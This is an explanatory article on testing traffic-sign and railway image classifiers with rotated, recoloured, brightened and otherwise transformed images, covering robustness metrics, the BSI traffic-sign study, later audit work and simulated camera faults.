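# Testing traffic-sign and railway image recognition with rotation, colour, brightness and background changes

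## How a test with transformed images works

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In a car, the picture may be a crop from the front camera, and the labels may include stop signs, speed limits and no-entry signs. On a train, the labels may be the aspects of a light signal. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. A developer supplies many correctly labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. For a new picture, the network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Nobody writes down a rule for what a stop sign looks like, so engineers can't check the program by reading it and have to test it instead.

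In the usual test, the developer sets aside some labelled pictures before training, called the held-out test set, and afterwards measures the share the network gets right, called the clean accuracy. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of sign photographs in 43 classes, has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. Clean accuracy mainly estimates how often the network is right on pictures from the same source as its training pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) observed in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that researchers judge most classifiers this way, even though many classifiers in use receive corrupted or low-quality pictures. If the people who built a collection drove on dry days with a level camera, its training and test images both show upright signs in daylight, and a clean accuracy of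 99% is weak evidence that the network will recognise a sign on a bent post at dusk.

A system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions (light, weather, type of route) in which it has to work. A test set rarely covers that domain evenly. Photographing and labelling new scenes to fill every gap is expensive, so testers use transformed images as a cheaper substitute.

### One label, many test cases

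A photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after it is rotated by 8 degrees. A change that leaves the correct answer the same is called a label-preserving transformation. The original image is already labelled, so the altered copy needs no new labelling. Applying 31 rotation angles to each GTSRB test image gives 391,530 test cases.

The idea comes from ordinary software testing. Programmers often have no independent way to tell whether an output is right, a difficulty they call the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a way round it in 1998, in a report that went online in 2020 as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). The tester takes a case that the program has apparently passed, derives a new case from it, and checks the two outputs against each other. *DeepRoad* (2018), which applied the method to networks that steer a car, gives the sine function as an example. A tester without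 a table of sines can still check that $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$ and that $\sin(x+2\pi) = \sin(x)$. A rule of this kind, which links the outputs for related inputs, is a metamorphic relation. For a classifier $f$ and a label-preserving transformation $t$ it reads

$$f(t(x)) = f(x).$$

*DeepTest* (2017) tested driving networks with transformed copies of seed images. *Sensitive Region-based Metamorphic Testing Framework using Explainable AI* (Torikoshi, Nishi and Takahashi, 2023) later set out the procedure for image recognition in general in four steps: state the relation, run the original images, transform them and run the copies, then check whether the relation holds, since a violation points to a possible fault.

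Because the relation uses no label, a network that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign both before and after the rotation still satisfies it. Testers with a labelled dataset can apply the stricter condition $f(t(x)) = y$, where $y$ is the correct label.

A test with transformed images works only if the original label is still correct after the change. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a transformation can fail as a test. It can alter the image so much that it no longer shows the labelled category, so an error can't be blamed on the model, or so little that the tester learns nothing when the model passes. They collected 50 techniques from 56 papers and found that images from generative adversarial networks (which synthesise pictures) scored among the lowest for realism. A model's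 error on such an image may be due to an artefact that no camera would produce.

### Formulas for rotation, brightness, hue and background

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Geometric transformations move pixels, and photometric transformations change their values.

Rotation by an angle $\theta$ about the centre of the picture sends the pixel at $(u, v)$ to a new position $(u', v')$, where

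$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta.$$

A pixel 20 places to the right of the centre, turned by 10°, lands at (19.70, 3.47), where the grid has no pixel. Software therefore usually works backwards. For each position in the new picture it computes where that point lay in the old one and blends the four surrounding pixels:

$$p = (1-a)(1-b)\,p_{00} + a(1-b)\,p_{10} + (1-a)b\,p_{01} + ab\,p_{11},$$

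where $a$ and $b$ are the fractional parts of the old position. This is bilinear interpolation, and it softens edges a little. On a sign only 30 pixels wide, some of the errors in a rotation test could come from the softening.

Rotation also pushes the old corners out of the frame and leaves new, empty ones. For a square picture the empty share is $1 - 2/(1+\sin\theta+\cos\theta)$, about 7% at 10° and 15% at 30°. Testers usually fill it with black, but a tilted camera would never produce black corners. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021) note in *ML4ML* that a rotation test may therefore also test cropping and background filling. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) checked whether the lost corners explained their results by placing each picture on a larger black canvas so that nothing left the frame. Accuracy still collapsed. But the kind of fill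 also mattered, because networks trained with one kind (black or mirrored) and tested with the other lost a significant amount of accuracy.

Brightness is a multiplication followed by clipping:

$$p' = \min(255,\ \max(0,\ \beta p)).$$

With $\beta = 1.5$, a pixel value of 100 becomes 150, while 180 and 240 both become 255. Darkening the image afterwards cannot restore the lost contrast between the two brighter pixels.

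To change colour, testers often convert the image to HSV, which describes a colour by its hue (an angle on a circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°), its saturation and its value (the largest of the three RGB numbers). A hue shift changes only the angle, $H' = (H + \delta) \bmod 360°$. For example, a 30° shift turns the dull red (200, 50, 50) into the orange (200, 125, 50). Pure greys don't change. A 120° shift turns red into green, which is harmless in a picture of a parked car but reverses the meaning of a railway signal.

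Background replacement needs a mask $m$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere:

$$x' = m \cdot x + (1-m) \cdot b,$$

with $x$ the original, $b$ the new background and pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Fractional mask values along the outline blend the two. Somebody, or some other program, has to draw the mask, and a mask one pixel too wide carries a rim of the old background into the new scene. Some early metamorphic relations for neural networks made no use of objects at all: as *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (2019) points out, they treated pixels as independent units.

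### Three scores from the same answers

Suppose a tester rotates each of ten pictures by five different angles. The results in this table are invented; ✓ marks a correct answer and ✗ a wrong one.

| Picture | Unaltered | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° | 25° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
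| E | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| F | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| G | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| H | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| I | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| J | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Errors | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Clean accuracy, measured on the unaltered pictures, is 9 out of 10. For $m$ pictures and $n$ angles, $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the model classifies picture $i$ correctly at angle $j$ and 0 otherwise. The unaltered picture is $j = 0$.

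Average accuracy under transformation is the share of correct answers when each picture gets a randomly drawn angle. If all five angles are equally likely, the expected value is

$$A = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij} = \frac{40}{50} = 80\%.$$

The robustness score starts from the pictures that the model gets right when they are unaltered, and keeps only those for which no tested angle produces an error:

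$$R = \frac{\sum_i c_{i0}\prod_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}}{\sum_i c_{i0}} = \frac{3}{9} \approx 33\%.$$

A single ✗ makes the whole product zero, so pictures D to I all score zero even though each fails at only one angle. Rotation lowers the model's average score by ten percentage points, while the robustness score shows that the model fails at some modest tilt on two thirds of the signs it recognises upright. Both results are correct, but the average is probably more relevant if a car takes thirty frames of a sign as it approaches and the software goes with the majority, and the robustness score if one wrong frame can trigger the brakes.

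The gap is just as visible in real networks. Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard, in 2015, with first observing that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks. Their experiment used standard networks for three well-known datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). They rotated each test picture by up to 30° either way, first by one random angle and then by 31 equally spaced angles. In the second test, they counted a picture as lost if any of the 31 angles caused an error. The last column shows the worst-angle accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, which is the robustness score because the 31 angles include 0°.

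| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Random angle | Worst of 31 angles | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 95.68% | 70.98% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 92.62% | 75.36% | 24.71% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 67.90% | 44.98% | 59.2% |

The obvious remedy is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of images to the training data. By training with random rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues raised worst-angle accuracy from 24.71% to 76.33% on CIFAR10, but only from 44.98% to 47.25% on ImageNet. *Beyond Lp Norms*, by Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, reports a larger improvement on ImageNet. They tested 24 transformations one at a time, including rotation and brightness, and kept the worst result from 50 random settings for each picture. Accuracy fell from 68.4% on unaltered pictures to an average of 21.4% across the 24 transformations. Training with one randomly transformed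 version of each picture raised that average to 50.0%. Part of this gain is due to an unusually weak baseline, because their starting network was trained without any augmentation.

The third score averages the error over severity levels, as in ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) to ImageNet pictures, each at five levels of severity. If the five angles in the invented table are the levels, the error rates are 0%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%, with a mean of 20%. Here this is simply 100% minus the average accuracy. What ImageNet-C added was a yardstick, since fog is harder than a change of brightness and raw error rates are therefore hard to compare. The Corruption Error of a model $f$ on corruption $c$ divides its errors by those of AlexNet, an older network:

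$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

Suppose an older model has error rates of 30%, 30%, 40%, 40% and 60% at the five angles. The newer model then scores $100/200 = 50\%$, which means it makes half as many errors. A second version of the measure, the Relative Corruption Error, first subtracts each model's clean error from its error at each angle. If the clean error is 10% for the newer model and 30% for the older one, rotation adds the same amount of error to both, and the score is $50/50 = 100\%$. The newer model makes fewer mistakes at every angle but is no better at withstanding rotation.

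Hendrycks and Dietterich found nearly this pattern in the networks of their day. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mean Corruption Error from 100% to 76.7%, but the mean Relative Corruption Error rose slightly, to 105.0%. A larger design, ResNeXt-101, reduced the relative error to 80.1%. ImageNet-C contains no rotations, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out, so a good result on it is not evidence that a network can recognise tilted signs.

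A single number can also fail to show how a model fails. Liao and colleagues compared twelve CIFAR10 networks that had almost the same share of pictures surviving every rotation within ±15°. They measured how much each network's internal signals differed between each pair of angles. These differences changed smoothly with the angle in some networks and jumped abruptly in others.

### Why a finite set of angles flatters the model

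A rotation range contains infinitely many angles, and a tester tries only some of them. A picture is truly robust over the range only if the model is right at every angle in it. Every truly robust picture therefore passes the test, but a picture that passes may still fail at an untested angle, so the measured robustness score is an upper bound on the true one.

In the invented table, a tester who had tried only 10° and 20° would have counted pictures H and F as failures and reported 7 out of 9, or 78%. Adding the other three angles lowers the score to 33%. Also testing at 12° or 22.5° could lower it further but never raise it.

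A model that passes at 10° and at 20° cannot be assumed to pass at the angles in between. Engstrom and colleagues found that, for a given picture, the angles that cause errors often lie in separate patches with correct answers between them, so the result depends on how many angles are tested. When they combined rotations with small shifts on CIFAR10, accuracy was 20.13% under the worst of ten random attempts and 2.80% under the worst of a full grid of 775 combinations. A search that followed the gradient of the network's error found fewer errors because it got stuck on local peaks, leaving accuracy at 62.69%. A weak search therefore overestimates a model's robustness, while certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee over every angle in a range, gives a lower bound on the true score.

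### Natural changes and changes chosen by an attacker

Much of the research literature uses "robustness" to mean resistance to adversarial attacks, which differ from the image changes described here. In a classic attack, the attacker computes a pattern $\delta$ for one particular network and picture and adds it to the pixel values to cause an error. A limit on the size of $\delta$ keeps the change nearly invisible. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast this worst case with the average case over naturally occurring corruptions. Torikoshi and colleagues distinguish tests of reliability, which use dirt, changing light and camera noise, from tests of security, which use changes designed to cause an error.

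The robustness score applies the worst case, an idea from security research, to changes that can occur without an attacker, such as a sign hanging at 17°. Some tests combine changes that could occur naturally with a position chosen by the tester. Torikoshi and colleagues altered one 10 × 10 pixel patch in pictures that a network had classified correctly, using ordinary changes such as blur or a black square. This caused errors in 5.48% of cases when the patch was at a random position, and in 10.37% when it was on the region that mattered most to the network's own prediction.

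Strength against pixel attacks is a poor guide to strength against rotation, so rotation has to be tested directly. A CIFAR10 network that Engstrom and colleagues had trained against pixel attacks scored 20.98% at the worst of the 31 angles, while the ordinary network scored 24.71%. The two kinds of strength are not wholly unrelated, since Hendrycks and Dietterich found that with one defence against pixel attacks, small natural changes flipped a network's answer 41% less often.

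### The Confiance.ai procedure and a taxonomy by cause

Someone also has to decide how much to transform the images and how much performance loss to accept. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes an engineering procedure for this from Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners. The procedure separates formal evaluation, which tries to prove that a model is robust within a range, from empirical testing with perturbed data. Formal methods do not suit every model, so the paper concentrates on empirical testing.

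The test starts from a written requirement that sets the largest tolerable deviation in the model's behaviour for a given intensity of perturbation. The engineer chooses a tool, perturbs the test set, and compares the model's performance on the perturbed and unaltered sets. If the difference is within the tolerance, the model meets the requirement. If it is slightly over, the engineer may lower the intensity until the model passes. If it is far over, the evaluation stops.

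The result of this procedure depends heavily on the choice of score and on whether testers may lower the intensity. With a tolerance of 15 percentage points, the invented model passes on average accuracy, which drops from 90% to 80%, but fails on worst-angle accuracy, which drops to 30%. Lowering the intensity is a sensible way to find out where a model works, but a pass at 8° is not enough if the operational design domain includes signs tilted by 20°.

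Awadid and Robert cannot publish the results of their industrial trials because they are confidential. Some figures are public for AIMOS, one of the tools, which automates metamorphic tests. According to CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, the carmaker Renault used it to rank weld-inspection models by how stable they remained as photographs of rear-axle welds got worse. A second trial tested 45 collision-avoidance networks from Airbus. When the geometry of an encounter was mirrored, 42 were more than 95% stable and the other three were 60% to 70% stable. Both accounts come from the tool's developer, and neither trial involved road signs or railways.

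The same nominal intensity level can alter a picture by different amounts in different test suites. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly existing suites alter a picture at each level. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the altered picture differs more from the original. At level 3 of 5, the brightness change gives 12.9 decibels in the ImageNet-C style suite and 17.6 in a suite built for research on image quality, so the squared pixel error is roughly three times as large in the first. A statement that a model withstands brightness level 3 therefore means little without the implementation or, better, the formula and its parameters.

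Becker and colleagues also sort degradations by where they arise (the environment, the sensor and optics, the image processing, or the data transfer) and by how they look in the final picture. Combining the two gives twelve groups, including colour, brightness and geometry (which includes rotation). Recording the cause is useful because changes that look similar can have different effects. For example, blur from an out-of-focus lens and blur from motion have different spatial structure, and a detector that works with one may fail with the other.

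The scheme fits traffic signs and railways imperfectly. It assigns rotation mainly to image processing because rotating an image is a software operation, but a sign usually looks tilted because its post is bent or the camera is at an angle. The scheme also has no separate group for replaced backgrounds. Becker and colleagues present the assignments as a convention and do not claim that they are the only correct ones. Their measurements of strength also need a clean original for comparison, which doesn't exist for a photograph taken in real fog or at night.

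## The German cybersecurity agency's test of two traffic-sign classifiers

In 2020 Germany's cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), and the Zurich company LatticeFlow tested two traffic-sign classifiers in this way. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes the study as the agency's first look at how far the reliability of such systems can be tested under different environmental conditions. A 2020 technical report contains the full results, and *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter account. It notes that there were far fewer results on naturally occurring changes than on attacks.

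Traffic signs are hard for image recognition because nobody controls the conditions on a road. The sign may be tilted, dirty or half hidden, the light changes with the hour and the season, and the camera may be worn or soiled. At border control, by contrast, officials can standardise the lighting around the camera.

### The photographs and the two networks

All the pictures came from GTSRB. They range from 25 to 266 pixels in height and from 25 to 232 in width. In the smallest, the digits on a speed-limit sign are only a few pixels tall.

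Berghoff's team trained two networks based on Inception-v3, an established design for image classification. The "pre-trained" network had already been trained on ImageNet before the team trained it further on traffic signs. The "self-trained" network was a smaller version trained from scratch.

| | Pre-trained | Self-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Inception-v3 | Reduced Inception-v3 |
| Earlier training | ImageNet | None |
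| Input size in pixels | 299 × 299 | 32 × 32 |
| Clean accuracy | 99.0% | 97.4% |

These accuracies correspond to about 126 and 328 errors on the full GTSRB test set. The input size matters because software rescales every picture before the network receives it. Enlarging a 25-pixel-wide sign to twelve times its width for the pre-trained network adds no detail, while shrinking a large, sharp photograph to 32 × 32 pixels removes most of its detail.

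The team also augmented the training data by cropping each picture at random to between 60% and 100% of its side length, rotating it by up to 15° either way, and changing its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue by a factor of up to 0.1. One picture in ten became greyscale. If a brightness factor of 0.1 means a change of up to 10%, a pixel value of 200 ends up between 180 and 220. A crop to 60% of the side length keeps 36% of the area, and rescaling then makes the sign up to 1.67 times as large. Both networks had therefore trained on many tilted, enlarged and slightly recoloured signs before the tests. The augmentation did not add stickers or patchy light.

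### Eighteen general changes

The tests covered eighteen general kinds of change, which Berghoff and colleagues call robustness properties:

- image noise: Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise
- pixel perturbations: large changes to a few pixels, or small changes to all of them
- geometric changes: rotation, translation (shifting the picture sideways or up and down), scaling, shearing, blurring, sharpening and flipping
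- colour changes: brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, greyscale and colour depth

They flipped a picture only if flipping didn't change the sign's class. A mirrored "keep right" sign shows "keep left", so its original label would be wrong.

The test used the robustness score, which counts a picture only if the network makes no errors anywhere in the tested range. The published account omits the ranges, which it leaves to the technical report, so its scores are hard to compare across properties. A rotation score of 97.6% would be unimpressive for a limit of 3° and very good for a limit of 30°. The account's score of 86.5% for rotations up to 15° is an invented example to explain the measure. Comparing the two networks on the same property is safer.

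| Property | Self-trained | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Brightness, whole picture | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Scaling | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| A few pixels, any amount | 61.3% | 96.8% |
| All pixels, small amount | 53.5% | 2.1% |
| Brightness, varying locally | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| One sticker | 33.8% | 27.2% |

Changes in hue, rotation and uniform brightness did limited damage, as did Gaussian noise, with scores of at least 93.9%. The lowest score was for brightness, where the self-trained network still failed on about one in sixteen of the signs it normally recognises, or roughly 750 signs in the test set, at one or more tested brightness levels.

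The augmentation probably explains part of these high scores. Berghoff and colleagues found that a network's weakness on a property correlated at least partly with how well the training pictures or the augmentation had covered it. But the augmentation can't explain all of the high scores, because it contained no Gaussian noise and both networks still scored above 95% on the noise test. The augmentation may also have affected the scaling result, since cropping and rescaling can enlarge a sign but never shrink it, while the scaling test did both. If the self-trained network failed mostly on shrunken signs, the augmentation would be the likely cause, but the published score doesn't separate shrunken signs from enlarged ones.

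### Pixel changes and camera noise

The pixel tests are closer to the attacks that security researchers study. In one of them, the tester may change a limited number of pixels by any amount. In the other, the tester may change every pixel value, but none by more than a small threshold $\varepsilon$. If $\delta$ is the pattern added to the picture, the two limits are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_0 \le k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

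where the first expression counts the changed pixels and the second is the largest single change.

The pre-trained network scored 96.8% when a few pixels changed and 2.1% when all of them changed slightly. Yet it scored 98.8% on Gaussian noise, which also changes all the pixels. The strengths of the two tests may differ, but a simplified network shows why the results could be so far apart anyway. Suppose the score for a label were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights $w_i$. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, and most of the effect cancels out. A tester who picks the worst direction for every pixel gets no cancellation, and the score falls by

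$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A 299 × 299 colour picture has 268,203 values to add up, compared with 3,072 for a 32 × 32 picture. This could be one reason the larger network did so much worse. It is at most part of the explanation, because real networks are not simple sums and Berghoff and colleagues allowed for the difference in resolution when they set up the tests.

The 2.1% figure is of little concern by itself for a car on an ordinary road, because camera noise is very unlikely to change every pixel in the direction worst for the classifier. It matters if someone can tamper with the image data.

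### Patchy light and stickers

A tree may shade the left half of a sign while the sun shines on the right half, and different surfaces absorb and reflect light differently. Multiplying every pixel by the same number doesn't capture these differences, so the BSI study included a test called adaptive brightness, in which some parts of the picture become brighter and others darker. One way to write this is to let the factor $\beta$ in the brightness formula vary with position in the picture.

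On a sign with a white face of value 160 and black digits of value 40, setting $\beta = 1.5$ everywhere changes the values to 240 and 60, so the white is still four times as bright as the black. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ on the left and 1.5 on the right changes the white face to 80 on the left and 240 on the right. This creates a strong edge down the middle of a plain white area, and a network could respond to it as if it were part of a digit.

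The self-trained network's score fell from 93.9% under uniform brightness to 37.4% under adaptive brightness, and the pre-trained network's fell from 96.6% to 56.1%. If both tests used the same limits, some drop was to be expected, because uniform brightness is a special case of adaptive brightness and any picture that fails the first test also fails the second. But the drop did not have to be this large. On the same assumption, 60% of the signs that withstood every uniform change on the self-trained network failed under adaptive brightness, as did 42% on the pre-trained network.

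With five brightness settings, a tester has five variants to try when the whole picture changes together and 625 when each quarter changes separately. A single error among the variants counts as a failure for that sign, so these numbers don't mean that patchy light on a road would cause errors half the time. Some of the 625 variants might never occur in real sunlight. Berghoff and colleagues argue, plausibly, that local variation is closer to real conditions than a uniform change, but they report no comparison with photographs of partly shaded signs. The test is therefore good evidence that a network can pass on uniform brightness and still be fragile under uneven light, but weak evidence of how often it would fail in traffic.

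The sticker test was the most specific to traffic signs. The testers included it because stickers on signs are not uncommon, especially in cities. They inserted a single generic sticker and varied its position, size and orientation. The self-trained network scored 33.8% and the more accurate pre-trained network scored 27.2%, so at least one placement caused an error for nearly three quarters of the signs that the pre-trained network recognised. A sticker at a random position would probably do less harm, as in Torikoshi and colleagues' patch experiment.

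Stickers also make it less safe to assume that the correct label stays the same. A sticker over the first digit of a 30 sign may hide the only thing that distinguishes it from an 80 sign, and a human driver couldn't read it either. The number of such cases among the failures depends on how large a sticker the testers allowed and where they allowed it.

Researchers have since studied the damage that builds up as traffic signs age. *SeoulTech develops AI framework to assess vision-system robustness* (Awan, 2026) describes AdvWT, a system from Seoul National University of Science and Technology that generates realistic wear on signs and shows how that wear can mislead recognition.

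The sticker test is also one of two in the table where the less accurate network did better. The pre-trained network had higher clean accuracy and did better on seven of the nine properties, so a developer might reasonably have expected it to do better on stickers too. The two networks differed in size, earlier training and input resolution, so it is impossible to tell from these results which difference was responsible.

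### Two changes at once

A real sign can be tilted, badly lit and out of focus at the same time, so as a first step Berghoff and colleagues tested pairs of properties. Most pairs scored lower than the single properties did. In their main example, the score was 94.7% for translation, 93.0% for scaling and 85.5% for both together.

Part of that drop is simple bookkeeping. The combined test includes pure shifts and pure changes of size, so every picture that fails one of the single tests should fail the combined test as well. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the expected score would be

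$$0.947 \times 0.930 \approx 0.881,$$

or 88.1%. The measured score is 2.6 points lower.

The conclusion holds even without assuming independence. Translation alone caused failures on 5.3% of the pictures, and scaling alone on 7.0%. Even if these groups didn't overlap, they would make up only 12.3% of the pictures, whereas the combined test caused failures on 14.5%. At least 2.2% of the pictures therefore passed every tested shift and size change separately but failed when the two were combined, so testing one property at a time would have missed them.

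A possible reason is that enlarging and shifting a sign together can push part of it out of the frame, even when neither change does so alone. Suppose a sign takes up 80% of the picture's width, with a 10% margin on each side. Enlarging it by a factor of 1.2 leaves a 2% margin on each side, and shifting the original sign by 8% also keeps it fully in the frame. Doing both cuts off part of the sign equal to 6% of the picture's width.

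The combination of enlargement and shifting is relevant to real cars because of how sign recognition is usually built. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues explain in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* that a detector draws a box around each object in the camera image, and a separate classifier then receives the contents of the box. If the box is slightly too tight and off-centre, the sign appears enlarged and shifted to the classifier.

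The effect is smaller in the other published example. The score was 96.1% with rotation, 96.9% with blur and 93.5% with both. If the failures were independent, the combined score would be 93.1%, and if they didn't overlap, it would be 93.0%, so pictures that already fail one of the single tests can account for the whole drop. The published decrease of 3.4 points is measured from the higher single score. Measured from the lower one, as in the translation example, it is 2.6 points. Testers can't assume that combining two changes always produces new failures, or that it never does.

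The single scores of 93.0% for scaling and 96.1% for rotation match neither network's scores in the basic tests, and Berghoff and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used different ranges for the combinations. The calculation above is still valid as long as the single and combined tests within each example used the same network, pictures and ranges, which seems likely because the figure presents them side by side.

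The combined scores are also upper bounds, and probably looser than the single scores. Two properties have many more joint settings than one, so a search with the same number of attempts covers them less thoroughly. Eighteen properties make 153 pairs and 816 triples, and each added property increases the number of settings to try.

### From the scores to cars on the road

The BSI study also sorted the failures into groups, because a score shows how many pictures fail but not what they have in common. For the "priority road" sign, the self-trained network's failures included groups with direct sunlight, very low brightness, partly hidden signs and similar backgrounds. A developer can respond by collecting or generating more training pictures of priority-road signs in direct sunlight. Berghoff and colleagues also recommend plotting the results across the whole range of a change, which would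 show, for instance, whether the failures under rotation are all near the limit of the range or start at 2°.

The agency is cautious about applying its results to real vehicles, because it trained both networks with very limited resources and expects carmakers' models, which have far more behind them, to be more robust on average. That seems right, but the agency tested no production model, and its own sticker result is a reason not to infer robustness from clean accuracy. It also tested only classifiers, on pictures that already contain a sign, so the scores don't cover signs that a detector misses.

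The study says that using models as brittle as these two networks where safety or security is at stake "seems audacious". It calls for a standard method, concrete test criteria and compulsory compliance checks. It supplies the method but none of the criteria. It sets no pass mark for any property and doesn't explain why a score of 94% under brightness changes would be acceptable in a car or why 56% would not.

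### BSI's later work on pass marks and guidelines

According to BSI's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency had been working on requirements for AI in transport with the association of Germany's technical inspection agencies (TÜV) since mid-2019. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), which came out of a joint workshop between BSI, TÜV and the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI, concluded that many methods for auditing AI were still research topics and not yet usable in practice.

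BSI ran the next project, AIMobilityAuditPrep, with the car-parts supplier ZF, and its final results appeared in December 2022. Alagarswamy and colleagues, who came from ZF, BSI and a TÜV company, drew up 50 requirements and tried out three of them on another GTSRB classifier. One requirement was that performance stay within an allowed worst-case error. The auditor chooses and justifies the parameters, describes the test, and then gives a verdict of pass or fail.

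The trial used heavy rain as the worst case and required an accuracy above 90%. Software drew rain onto 2,580 pictures, and the network classified about 79% of them correctly, so it failed. Chance can't explain the gap, because the margin of error with that many pictures is under two percentage points. A second version of the test used a pixel attack instead of rain, and accuracy fell to about 21%. The network met the other two requirements, one on separating training data from test data and the other on heat maps of the image regions that influenced its decisions.

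The 79% can't be compared with the scores in the 2020 study because it is an accuracy under one simulated condition, which is a more lenient measure than the robustness score. The comparison would also be unfair because the team had trained this network without any augmentation. They don't report its accuracy on clean images, so it is unclear how much of the error was due to the rain. They chose the 90% pass mark only as an example. In a real audit, they write, experts would have to justify the pass mark and check whether the simulated rain resembles real rain. The trial shows that an auditor can use a transformation test to pass or fail a classifier once somebody has set the threshold, but not how to choose that threshold. The team wanted to continue with actual hardware and test facilities, and with more complete systems than a single classifier.

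B2B Cyber Security reported that a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was to produce concrete test criteria. In slides for a conference of the EU's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2023) presented both projects as examples within a broader plan for modular technical guidelines that would feed into standards and regulation. In January 2025, BSI submitted a guideline from the road-vehicle part of that plan, *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), to the United Nations working party on automated and connected vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists the guideline under an agenda item for exchanging views on AI in vehicles.

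BSI has also looked into the mathematical guarantees that Berghoff and colleagues considered out of reach for large networks in 2021. BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) includes best-practice guidelines for verifying neural networks. Its newest framework, a draft published in July 2026, is for auditing trustworthy AI in general, not just in cars. usd's *A5* (2026) gives 31 August 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft.

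## Camera faults and real low light in traffic-sign recognition

BSI's two networks did well when software brightened or darkened whole pictures, but those pictures came from a working camera. A car's camera lens can crack or ice over, and a photograph taken at dusk differs from one taken at midday in more than brightness. Some experiments come closer to these conditions by simulating the pictures a faulty camera would produce, and others by testing networks on real photographs taken in different light.

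### Simulated camera faults

In a digital camera, light passes through the lens to a sensor covered by a Bayer filter, a mosaic that lets only red, green or blue light reach each sensor element. A processor then fills in the missing colours (demosaicing), reduces noise and corrects lens errors. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) simulated 13 ways these parts can fail or bad weather can interfere with them.

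Most faults had several settings, so the software made 103 altered versions of each sign picture. It imitated dirt (36 versions), cracked lenses (15), rain, ice and condensation by laying a ready-made picture of the effect over the sign. It also blurred the sign by 11 amounts and set its brightness to 8 levels. To imitate dead sensor elements, it blackened whole lines or up to 1,000 random pixels. Greyscale pictures represented a missing Bayer filter, and speckle noise represented a processor that no longer removes noise.

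The signs came from GTSRB and two other public collections, BelgiumTSC and Italy's DITS. The team used three networks already trained on ImageNet. These were AlexNet, which is older and simpler, MobileNetV2, which is small and efficient, and InceptionV3, which both of BSI's networks are based on.

The task was easier than BSI's because the team merged the signs into nine categories by colour, shape and content to compare the three countries. Only eight of these categories occur in GTSRB, so each holds on average more than five of its 43 classes. Some mistakes that would matter to a driver therefore count as correct, such as reading a 30 limit as an 80 if all the speed limits are in one category.

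On unaltered pictures, the best network was right 99.35% of the time on GTSRB, 99.72% on BelgiumTSC and 96.03% on DITS. On GTSRB, the coloured halos of an uncorrected lens lowered accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, and the worst dirt lowered it by only 2.3. Cracked lenses, ice, extreme brightness and noise lowered accuracy much more, and at the worst noise setting the best network was right on only 42% of the signs.

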